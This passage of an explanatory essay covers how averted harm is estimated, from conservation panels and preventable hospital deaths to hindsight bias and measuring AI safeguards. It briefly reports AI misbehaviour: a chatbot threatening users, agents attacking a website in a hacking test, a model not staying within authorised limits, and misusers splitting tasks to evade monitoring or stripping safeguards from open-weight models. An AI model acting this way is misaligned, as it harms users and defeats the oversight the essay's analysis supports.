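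The evidence is strongest for the nine species in the first row, since they would have disappeared without captive breeding. For those species, the extinction averted is the loss of the last captive animals, whereas the panel estimated extinction in the wild. The other estimates depend on the panel's judgement, and everyone on the panel co-wrote the study. Many work for conservation organisations, which have an interest in showing that conservation works. The briefings summarised the main arguments that each species would have died out, but the article mentions no summary of the arguments that it would have survived.

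Bolam and colleagues did not use test questions, so nobody knows how well calibrated the panel was. They report high agreement for 22 of the 39 species rated above 50%, and medium agreement for the other 17. "High" means only that more than half of the panel chose the same one of seven probability bands. They also held two calls for each group of animals, with mostly different people, which provides a better check. Using only the scores from the second call would change the upper figures from 32 birds to 30 and from 16 mammals to 17. The procedure therefore gives fairly repeatable answers, though both calls used the same briefings.

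Some of the extinctions that Bolam and colleagues count as prevented by 2020 may only have been delayed. They include the vaquita, a small porpoise, although only six were known to remain in 2018. For 2010 to 2020 alone, they estimate that there would have been 12 to 26 times as many extinctions without conservation, but they calculate this ratio by dividing by a single known extinction. If later discoveries show that species kept disappearing at the rate before 2010, the ratio will fall to between two and four.

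### Would the patient have lived?

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed up to 98,000 Americans a year. Such estimates depend on doctors reading patients' records and judging which deaths better care would have prevented. Because the harm has already happened, the doctors must estimate what would have happened with a response, rather than without one.

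Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer examined these judgements in 2001. According to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), 14 specialists in internal medicine produced 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* reports that they rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable with the best care, and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But they judged that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good health.

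Out of 1,000 such deaths, 227 were possibly preventable, but only about 5 patients would have been alive and well three months later. The gap arises partly because "possibly" covers small chances and because many of the patients were already close to death. The figure of 5 in 1,000 is an average of probabilities rather than a count of patients, since 0.5% of 111 deaths is less than one patient.

These percentages measure different things. If a hospital kills a man by giving him the wrong drug, it has made a serious mistake even if he had only a week to live. But a safety programme that prevents the mistake saves only a week of life, far less than if the patient had been healthy. An estimate of "lives saved" that doesn't account for how much longer people live can therefore be off by a factor of ten or more.

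Reviewers also disagree about individual cases. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* found that the reliability of their ratings, meaning the share of variation due to real differences between deaths rather than to reviewers or chance, was 0.27 in the British data and 0.23 in the American data. Asking for a percentage instead of a verbal category made almost no difference. Nearly all earlier studies found similar values.

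Averaging several reviewers helps. If r is the reliability of one reviewer and k reviewers judge each case independently, the reliability of their average is

$$R_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With r = 0.25, a reliability of 0.8 requires 12 reviewers per death. Hayward and Hofer had between three and four, which gives a little over 0.5.

Unreliable ratings can also inflate the total when preventable deaths are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 deaths were truly preventable. A reviewer recognises 8 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. The reviewer reports that 5.8% of deaths were preventable, when the true share is 1%. Examining more deaths would not remove this error. If three reviewers judged each death independently and the majority decided, they would flag about 16, much closer to the true 10. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) note in *The prevalence of potentially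 preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* that published estimates range from 6% to 27% of hospital deaths. This kind of error may help explain that range.

A commentary in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2001), objected that by 2001 most doctors disliked the high official figures, so Hayward's reviewers may have unconsciously wanted to show that things were not so bad. It also noted that their 6% was close to the 8% in an earlier study, done before the controversy. That agreement is some evidence against a large bias, though two studies that use the same unreliable method can share an error. The earlier figure does not rebut the 0.5%, because it did not take account of how long the patients would have lived.

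Case reviews are least useful for judging a particular hospital. The British government planned to rank English hospitals using reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) considered this unsuitable in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, partly because reviewers cannot reliably tell whether any one death was avoidable. If the reviews were divided equally among 150 hospitals, each hospital would also have only about 13 a year.

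### Forecasting the effect of AI safeguards

Researchers can also ask experts about possible future harms. The largest study of this kind on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and how this chance would change in various scenarios.

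| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the last scenario, AI companies keep the weights of their most capable models private, so that nobody can download a model and remove its protections. They also add measures against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering dangerous requests. The law requires companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check their customers and orders.

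The estimated effect of this package is 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85 percentage points a year. Since each such epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, that is at least 850 deaths a year on average. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 1.5% and the 0.4% but not the 1.25%, so a reader could easily take the effect to be 1.1 points. The 0.85 points also include the effect of DNA screening, so we can't credit them to the AI safeguards alone.

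Subtracting one median from another can mislead too. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.1%, 1.25% and 5% without the safeguards, and at 0.1%, 0.4% and 4.9% with them. The median falls by 0.85 percentage points, but the experts expect falls of 0, 0.85 and 0.1 points respectively, so the median expected fall is only 0.1 points.

A forecast of the risk "given that the safeguards are in place" may also fail to show what effect the safeguards would have. An expert who thinks governments would require DNA screening only after a frightening attack could reasonably give a *higher* risk for a world with screening, even while believing that screening works. To ask about the effect, a survey has to specify that the worlds with and without screening are the same up to the day of the new law.

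Even a perfectly worded forecast records only what experts believe about a safeguard. Measuring the safeguard's effect would require data on what happens with and without it, such as a trial in which some participants use protected models. Observing whether an epidemic occurs in 2028 would not be enough, because the median estimates imply a 98.75% chance of no such epidemic that year without the package and 99.6% with it. If those probabilities were right and stayed the same, it would take about 350 years without an epidemic before the evidence would favour "the package works" over "it does nothing" by 20 to 1.

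Other estimates offer limited support. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a six-parameter model to estimate the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. It finds that AI help with laboratory work and planning could raise that risk from 0.15% to 1.0% without further mitigation. Six experts and five top forecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. These results look similar to the institute's, but they are not independent confirmation because Righetti also drew on forecasting surveys and expert interviews. His 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%, which covers both a minor concern and an emergency.

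Researchers have also begun to use language models in place of human experts, as in the cyberattack models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that the simulated experts' estimates can correlate well with those of human experts. However, a language model that imitates experts closely will also reproduce their mistakes. The report also warns that groups of human experts diverge, and that checking either kind of estimate against known outcomes remains an unsolved problem.

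### Comparing the forecasts with a laboratory trial

In the 2025 survey, most experts thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory provided a second check. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them, as described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

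| Median forecast of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All the medians were too high, and all implied that AI would help. Chance is unlikely to explain the overestimates. If the superforecasters' 16% had been the true success rate for people with AI, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 trials.

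The superforecasters predicted completion rates most accurately. But the harm a safeguard could avert depends on how much AI adds, and it is less clear which group predicted that best. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI doubles the success rate, while the virologists' imply that it raises the rate by a third. The virologists greatly overestimated novices in general but expected AI to give them less relative help. This could be chance, since there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

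So forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a written test and overestimated how useful it would be in a laboratory. Because these errors go in opposite directions, nobody can correct the risk forecasts simply by scaling them up or down.

The trial changed opinions about an epidemic only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk for 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also picked out the 15 people who had been most accurate on 12 questions with known answers, an approach similar to Cooke's method. Their original median was 0.18%, but the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, so selecting the best forecasters did little to narrow the disagreement.

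The median of 0.3% before the trial is puzzling, because AI had by then passed the virology test, and the earlier experts had said the risk would be 1.5% if that happened. The later group was a different set of people, and they may have been counting on safeguards that companies had added since. But people's answers to "what if" questions may also be a poor guide to what they will think when the condition comes true. If so, the forecast of 0.4% with safeguards is less reliable too, because it answers the same sort of question.

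Neither check tested a forecast about a safeguard. An AI company could test this by asking experts to predict how many of 200 attempts to get dangerous help from a model will succeed with its safeguards on, and how many with them off. It could then make the attempts, score the experts, and give more weight to the accurate experts' estimates of harm in the outside world. Those experts would have shown that they can predict how often a safeguard blocks a request, but not that they can predict what an attacker does after being refused.

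## Hindsight and outcome bias in judging prevention

Most people who judge a response already know how things turned out, which can distort their judgement in two ways. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think a known outcome was more likely than one would have thought beforehand. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when one knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew.

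Suppose a pilot cancels a flight because there is a 10% chance of dangerous ice on the route, and no ice forms. A passenger who says that anyone could have seen there would be no ice is showing hindsight bias. A passenger who accepts the 10% but calls the cancellation a bad decision because no ice formed is showing outcome bias. In symbols,

$$\begin{aligned}\text{hindsight bias}&=P(o\mid\text{judge knows }o)-P(o\mid\text{judge does not know }o),\\ \text{outcome bias}&=R(\text{good result},\,p)-R(\text{bad result},\,p).\end{aligned}$$

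P is the judge's estimate of how likely outcome o was beforehand. R is the judge's rating of the decision, and p is the stated chance of a good result, which is the same in both terms.

### Who won the war in Nepal?

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 article, describes the founding experiments. Students in Israel read a short passage about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of them read a false one.

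Students who had read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, announcing an outcome raised the average probability that participants gave it, by 10.8 percentage points overall.

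The announced outcome also changed which facts students considered important. The passage mentions that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

Learning an outcome can give people good reason to change their minds, since it may reveal something about the situation. Fischhoff therefore asked new students to answer as they would have if they had *not* known what happened. They still rated the announced outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it did. When others had to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome, the difference was 8.7 points.

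People's memories of their own forecasts change in the same way. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. They could have learned from their original forecasts, because too many of the events they had called very unlikely took place, but the estimates they remembered showed almost none of these surprises.

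### How strong the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.42. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) had earlier combined 122 studies and reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations.

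So the two reviews report nearly the same effect size, though Christensen-Szalanski and Willham call it small. They calculate that the bias would change the decisions of between 0% and about 25% of people, depending on how familiar the task is and what kind of outcome people learn about. Both reviews also found larger effects with general-knowledge questions. Judging a past response is more like judging the case histories, where Guilbault and colleagues found a weaker effect.

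Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications from the open-science group FORRT, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, smaller projects from 2024 and 2025, count as failed replications.

 The two reviews cover far more data than these failed attempts, so the bias is probably real but less dependable than its fame suggests.

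### The same operation, with a different ending

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, kept the probabilities fixed and varied only the result. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Twenty American students rated this decision and others on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The decision to operate received an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

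Each student saw both versions of every case, at different points in the questionnaire. Across seven pairs, students rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure 44% of the time, and lower 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome *should* count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias.

A patient's death might suggest that the surgeon was unskilled, which could explain the lower ratings without outcome bias. To address this, a later experiment told participants that the doctor who made the decision did not perform the operation and knew only what they had read. The bias remained, but it was only about 3 points on a 60-point scale. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people, showing each person only one version, and again found that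 outcomes affected the ratings.

Professionals also judge decisions by their outcomes. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to rate the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points.

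The experiment doesn't separate the two biases. A reviewer who learns of a permanent injury may think it was easier to foresee than it was, or may accept that it was unlikely and still blame the doctor. The doctors who judged whether hospital deaths were preventable knew that every patient had died, and either bias could have made them judge the care more harshly.

### When the harm does not come

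Suppose engineers think a town's dam has a 50% chance of being unsound. An unsound dam has an 80% chance of failing this winter and a sound one has none, so the overall risk of failure is 40%. A repair would cut an unsound dam's chance of failing to 8%, and the overall risk to 4%. The town pays for the repair, and the dam holds. By the engineers' figures, the repair reduced the risk by 36 percentage points.

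The quiet winter is weak evidence that the dam was sound all along. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{held after repair})=\frac{0.5\times0.92}{0.5\times0.92+0.5\times1}\approx0.48.$$

The engineers should now put the risk of the dam failing in another such winter without the repair at 0.48 × 80%, or about 38%. If the dam had held *without* a repair, they could have lowered their estimate to 13%.

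Hindsight bias changes people's estimates more than the evidence justifies. In Fischhoff's experiments, telling people an outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it, on average. If learning that the dam held has the same effect, someone who would have given the unrepaired dam a 60% chance of holding now gives it 75%, so the risk without the repair seems to have been 25% instead of 40%. Their estimate of the risk with the repair drops from 4% to 2%. The repair then appears to have reduced the risk by 23 percentage points instead of 36, and it looks more like a waste of money.

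This assumes that the effect also applies when people judge what would have happened without the repair, which nobody saw. It could easily apply, because a question like "How likely was the dam to fail?" doesn't mention the repair. The Nixon study also found the bias for events that had not happened. But none of these experiments tested a harm that somebody had acted to prevent, so the 23-point figure is only an illustration.

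Outcome bias may help the town's engineers, since they ordered a repair and the dam held. But it would equally help a neighbouring town that ignored the same warning and was lucky. It can also hurt the engineers if people see the outcome as an expensive repair followed by an ordinary winter.

| What the judge takes as the outcome | Hindsight bias | Outcome bias |
|---|---|---|
| The dam held | The danger seems to have been small | Favours the repair |
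| The town paid and nothing happened | The waste seems to have been foreseeable | Counts against the repair |
| A flood came and the repaired dam withstood it | The flood seems to have been foreseeable | Favours the repair |

One of Baron and Hershey's experiments with money shows why the second row matters. A man chose a certain $100 over an even chance of $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 18.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, but 12.4 if it would have paid $200. The town also chose the safer option, but nobody can say whether the dam would have held without repairs. People have to imagine the result, and hindsight bias encourages them to imagine that it would have held.

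After a disaster, both biases increase blame, because the disaster seems more foreseeable and the decision seems worse. After a quiet winter, the biases can work against each other, and these experiments can't show which is stronger. Quiet winters also get less scrutiny because, as Baron and Hershey remark, people don't usually set up inquiries into policies that turn out well.

### "It almost happened"

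Experts also judge what would have happened otherwise by their own theories. In research published in 1998, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that specialists in world politics tended to reject *close-call counterfactuals*, claims that history nearly took a different course, when these threatened an explanation of the past that they favoured. But when one of their own forecasts failed, they were more willing to accept that the predicted event had almost happened. For example, someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could argue that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Both tendencies were stronger among specialists who preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions.

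Hindsight bias alone would make everyone think the dam had been safer than it was. Tetlock's finding suggests that the engineers who gave the warning will say the dam nearly failed, while those who dismissed it will say the dam was never close to failing. Both sides can therefore keep their views after the same uneventful winter, and an analyst can't correct their estimates by adding the same amount to each.

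Some close calls are real, as accident precursors at nuclear plants show. A claimed close call is more convincing if people agreed beforehand what would count as one. Suppose both sides write down in the autumn that the old spillway, the channel that carries away excess water, would fail if the lake rose above 12 metres. If the lake reaches 13 metres in January, the sceptics can't easily say the danger was imaginary.

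### Hiding the outcome and writing down the forecast

Telling people to disregard the outcome barely helps, as Fischhoff's second experiment showed, so it is safer not to tell them the outcome. PSNet, an American government website on patient safety, recommends that an independent panel assess a patient's care without learning the result. Caplan and colleagues' experiment suggests that this could matter a great deal, since changing only the outcome moved the ratings by about 30 points. However, the experiment did not test a panel without outcome information, and such a panel could still disagree or make mistakes for other reasons.

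To keep the outcome hidden, reviewers could judge the dam from documents that existed on the day of the decision, mixed with documents from dams that failed. Someone who writes a summary afterwards may choose facts based on the outcome, just as knowing the outcome changed which facts the students thought relevant. The outcome can't be hidden in famous cases such as Y2K. Hiding it also prevents reviewers from learning what it can teach them about the danger, so they should first record a judgement without it, then see the outcome and explain any revision.

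Another common suggestion is to have people argue the opposite case. Someone who thinks the repair was wasted would describe how the dam could have failed without it, and someone who thinks it saved the town would describe how the dam could have held anyway. This should help if people have stopped noticing the evidence that doesn't fit the outcome. But Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. That comparison combines different remedies and kinds of study, so some of the remedies may still work.

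Arguing the opposite case is even less likely to remove outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked participants how important the arguments for and against each decision were. When doctors had made the decision, participants gave more weight to the arguments in its favour if the outcome was good. When patients had made it, the outcome had no clear effect on how participants weighed the arguments, but it still biased their ratings of the decision.

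A written forecast removes the need to rely on memory. Before winter, the engineers should record the risk both with and without the repair. If they recorded only the 4% risk with the repair, it would later look like proof that there had been little danger. They can then check their accuracy across many dams. If they gave 50 unrepaired dams a 40% risk each, about 20 should fail. If only 5 do, the engineers exaggerated the danger about fourfold, and readers should be equally suspicious of their claims about the repaired dams. This check is fair only if the unrepaired dams resemble the repaired ones.

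Even a perfect record of the probabilities doesn't prevent outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's participants were told that the risk of death was 8%, and they still rated the decision worse when the patient died. The town would therefore need independent reviewers to rate the decision itself in the autumn, before anyone knows whether the dam will hold.

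## Why the effects of AI safeguards are hard to identify

AI developers use many safeguards, but hardly anyone has measured how much harm they avert. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, found limited evidence on how well the industry's risk management works in practice. According to the report, it is also too early to assess in detail how recent laws, such as California's, will affect risks.

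More data would solve only some of the problems that make the effects of AI safeguards hard to measure. Problems of identification would remain even with endless records of the present kind. The few companies that matter may all act at once, refused users may go to other models, capabilities may change too fast for past harm to be a guide, and companies may add safeguards just when the danger is growing. Recorded misuse may also depend on how hard companies look for it. The remaining problems are shortages of data, since the worst harms may be too rare to count without a larger study and outsiders may need better access to the data.

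### Few companies, acting at about the same time

A small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications that affect billions of people. Their developers often add similar protections at about the same time. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If every important developer adds a filter to its worldwide service within a few months, researchers have no similar service without a filter to use as a comparison.

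This rules out many comparisons between companies, but a company can still compare its own users by turning the filter off for a random group of them. The average effect across all its accounts will be smaller than the effect on accounts whose requests the filter blocks, because most accounts never make a request that it would block.

The company needs the first figure to decide whether to launch the filter, and the second measures how much difference a refusal makes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the effect of offering people AI and the effect of using it, and advises researchers to report both.

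Randomising accounts can't measure the effect of a decision that applies to the whole company, such as pausing training or keeping a model private.

### Where refused users go

Even a perfect experiment inside one company can miss harm that moves to another company's model. Let B be the number of attempts at misuse that a safeguard blocks, and a the share of them that users repeat on another model. Let h₁ be the average harm an attempt would have caused on the first model, and h₂ the average harm it causes on the other. Then

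$$\text{harm averted}=B\,(h_1-a\,h_2).$$

Suppose a company blocks 1,000 attempted frauds that would have cost victims $500 each on average. From its own records, the company would estimate that it averted $500,000 of harm. But if 60% of the fraudsters switch to a rival's model and steal $400 each, $240,000 of the harm still happens, and the safeguard averted only $260,000.

Open-weight models make the effects of safeguards harder to detect. Anyone can download the numerical parameters, or weights, of such a model and run it on their own computer. Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove its safeguards more easily, that its developer has trouble monitoring its use, and that nobody can recall it. They estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent tests.

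But displacement is rarely complete. Many people lack the skill or motivation to remove a model's safeguards. Even taking a model off the main download sites significantly hinders many casual misusers, though determined ones can find copies elsewhere. Someone who switches to a less capable model may also do less damage. These are good reasons to expect safeguards to avert some harm, but they aren't enough to determine the value of a.

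An unplanned outage could provide a rough estimate of how much misuse moves to other services. If one service goes down for a day and receives 1,000 fewer suspicious requests than usual, and other services receive 300 more, then at least 30% of the requests probably moved. But a criminal may wait out a short outage, while a permanent refusal gives him more reason to switch. Researchers could also use bank records to measure fraud, since these include victims' losses regardless of which model the fraudster used.

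Displacement also makes the effect of one company's safeguard depend on its rivals. Suppose criminals commit 900 frauds a year using any of three equally good models, and will use whichever one lets them. When the first company adds a safeguard, it averts nothing, and neither does the second company's. The third company's safeguard averts all 900 frauds, but only because the other two are already in place. The sensible estimand is therefore the effect of all three together. (If an open-weight model would serve the criminals just as well, even all three avert nothing.)

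This matters because some companies judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technologies. In the example, each of the first two companies could truthfully say that removing its safeguard would add no marginal risk as long as the third company had no safeguard. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up over time.

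### New models with new safeguards

The best models improve significantly from month to month, so the harm last year's model did is a poor estimate of the harm this year's model would do without its safeguards. Suppose a company's old model contributes to 100 frauds a month, and its successor, which has new safeguards, contributes to 120. The safeguards may still have prevented frauds, because the new model could have contributed to more than 120 without them.

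| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | Not observed |
| New model | Not observed | 120 |

The new safeguards averted 60 frauds if the new model would have contributed to 180 with the old safeguards, and none if it would have contributed to only 120. The records fit both explanations equally well, and another year of the same records would not show which is correct.

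Companies often add safeguards because a model looks dangerous. Many have published *if-then commitments* to strengthen a model's protections if it reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Medical researchers call the resulting problem *confounding by indication*. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so the drugs can seem to make people worse. Regression to the mean made speed cameras look too effective, but confounding by indication can make a useful safeguard look harmful when the danger is rising steadily.

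The company can fill in the missing cell by testing the new model with both the old and the new safeguards. If it can tolerate the harm for a few weeks, it could also keep the old safeguards for a random share of users. Both groups would then have the same model in the same week, so rapid progress would not bias the comparison. The estimate would soon go out of date, so the company would have reason to repeat the experiment.

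Outsiders can try to estimate the effects of safeguards by comparing companies. Companies apply safeguards at different thresholds, so two models with similar capabilities may have different safeguards. But the companies may also have different customers and monitor them differently, so this comparison provides weaker evidence than an experiment.

Another option is to attack successive releases and compare the results. Bengio and colleagues report developers' results for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. For major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over time but remained relatively high.

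A lower success rate for test attacks is good evidence that models became harder to attack, but harm may not fall in proportion. Suppose the chance of success falls from 5% to 2% per attempt, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who tries 10 times then succeeds 18% of the time instead of 40%, but one who tries 100 times still succeeds 87% of the time instead of 99%. Developers also train models to resist known attacks, so a test that reuses old attacks can make a new model look safer than it is.

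### Better monitoring, more recorded misuse

A company can count only the misuse it detects, so its figures have the same weakness as a factory's near-miss reports.

Suppose 1,000 people a month misuse a service and the company detects 20% of them. It then installs better monitoring, which deters half of the misusers and detects 60% of the rest. The number of misusers falls from 1,000 to 500 a month, but the number detected rises from 200 to 300. Someone who relied on the company's published counts would conclude that misuse had risen by 50%.

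Recorded misuse can also fall without any change in actual misuse, because users may learn to split harmful tasks into innocent-looking questions that monitoring detects less often.

The company can run the new monitoring on its old conversations if it hasn't deleted them to protect users' privacy. In the example, it would find 600 cases in the earlier month, compared with 300 now, which correctly shows that misuse has halved. This doesn't work if misusers have since changed how they phrase their requests.

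*Capture–recapture*, a method that biologists use to count wild animals, can estimate the cases that the monitoring misses. It needs two detection methods that work independently. If one finds n₁ cases, the other finds n₂, and m cases appear on both lists, then

$$\text{actual misuse}\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose the new monitoring finds 300 cases, human reviewers working separately find 200, and 120 cases are on both lists. The reviewers' list acts as a sample of all misuse. The monitoring found 120 of the reviewers' 200 cases, or 60%, so if its 300 cases are 60% of all misuse, the estimated total is 500. This estimate is too low if both methods miss the same subtle cases, which is likely if the company trained the monitoring software on its reviewers' decisions.

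### Harms too rare to count

Mass-casualty attacks are too rare to count in an experiment on users. Even a harm that affects one person in a million requires tens of millions of users in each group. A lack of disasters is also weak evidence of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

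Researchers can instead measure an earlier step, such as whether a would-be attacker gets useful help. This is worthwhile because a safeguard that blocks no dangerous help can't avert much harm by blocking. But a safeguard may have a large effect on that step and still avert little harm.

Suppose 40 attackers would get help from an unprotected model. Ten are skilled, each with a 5% chance of carrying out an attack, and 30 are novices, each with a 0.1% chance. A safeguard stops all the novices but none of the skilled attackers. The number who get help falls by 75%, from 40 to 10, but the expected number of attacks falls by only 6%, from 0.53 to 0.50. In a test that used only novices, the safeguard would stop every attacker.

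Some measures don't detect the harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which training language models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Yet these models scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, while subtler biases remain. A study that counted only the open statements would overestimate the harm averted.

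### Who holds the records

Much of the evidence needed to check a safeguard belongs to the company that built it. Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers have limited information about how developers test and monitor their systems, or how well different protections work.

People who sue over harm from AI have a similar problem. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that such cases often fail before trial. A claimant needs evidence to persuade the court to order the company to release its records, but often can't get that evidence without the records.

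Companies also have reasons not to publish bad news or even write it down. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues complain that the company never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. They also quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible danger could later help the company's opponent in a lawsuit.

Giving regulators more information does not necessarily solve the problem. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses *information capture*, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply.

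But governments could change who has access by requiring companies to let independent researchers run approved analyses on company computers and take away only the totals. When Casper and colleagues compared the rules in six countries and the EU in February 2025, only the EU required developers to report on how they monitored models after release. Researchers would also need to know what else the company changed during the study. The academics who studied Facebook's feed in 2020 had unusually good access, but their published comparison was still hard to interpret because Meta took emergency measures during the study.

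### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking skills. On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The Associated Press reported another pause in September. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

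The dates of these decisions are public, but no published outcome data over time show what the decisions prevented. OpenAI acted because of worrying incidents, so comparing the weeks before and after a pause would be misleading. Other companies are poor comparisons because they had different models and problems. The number of unauthorised actions during a pause is also uninformative, because paused agents can't take any.

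Suppose a pause postpones a million hours of agents' work, and agents take 3 unauthorised actions per 100,000 hours. The company avoids 30 such actions while the pause lasts. If it later runs the same million hours with the same safeguards, the pause has only delayed those actions. If it instead uses the pause to add safeguards that cut the rate to 1 per 100,000 hours, 10 actions occur and the safeguards avert 20. The pause caused that reduction only if the company would not have added the same safeguards without it.

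A company could do most of this calculation itself if it recorded agents' hours and unauthorised actions in the same way before and after the pause. The effect of shelving a release is harder to estimate because it depends on what people would have done with the model and whether they did the same things with a competitor's model instead.

### Which methods suit which harms

*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends specifying, for each kind of harm, how it arises, where a rule could interrupt it and what evidence would distinguish between rival explanations. The answers differ so much that no single method can measure every safeguard. (Loss of control, in the last row, means that AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them.)

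| Harm | Usable methods | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | Random holdouts, staged rollouts | Fraud is common, victims report it within months, and the company can refund them |
| Sexual images of real people | Time series of public posts, identical test requests before and after a change | Outsiders can count public images but not private ones, and a holdout would expose people who never agreed to it |
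| Self-harm conversations | Random comparison of two plausible safeguards, follow-up of volunteers | Warning signs are common enough to compare, but a fall in them may not mean fewer injuries |
| Cyberattack | Staged attacks, near-miss records, simulation | Testers can measure what a safeguard blocks, but attackers switch tools and victims seldom know which model they used |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Laboratory trials of harmless substitute tasks, expert judgement | Attacks are too rare to count, and trials can't show how many people would attempt one |
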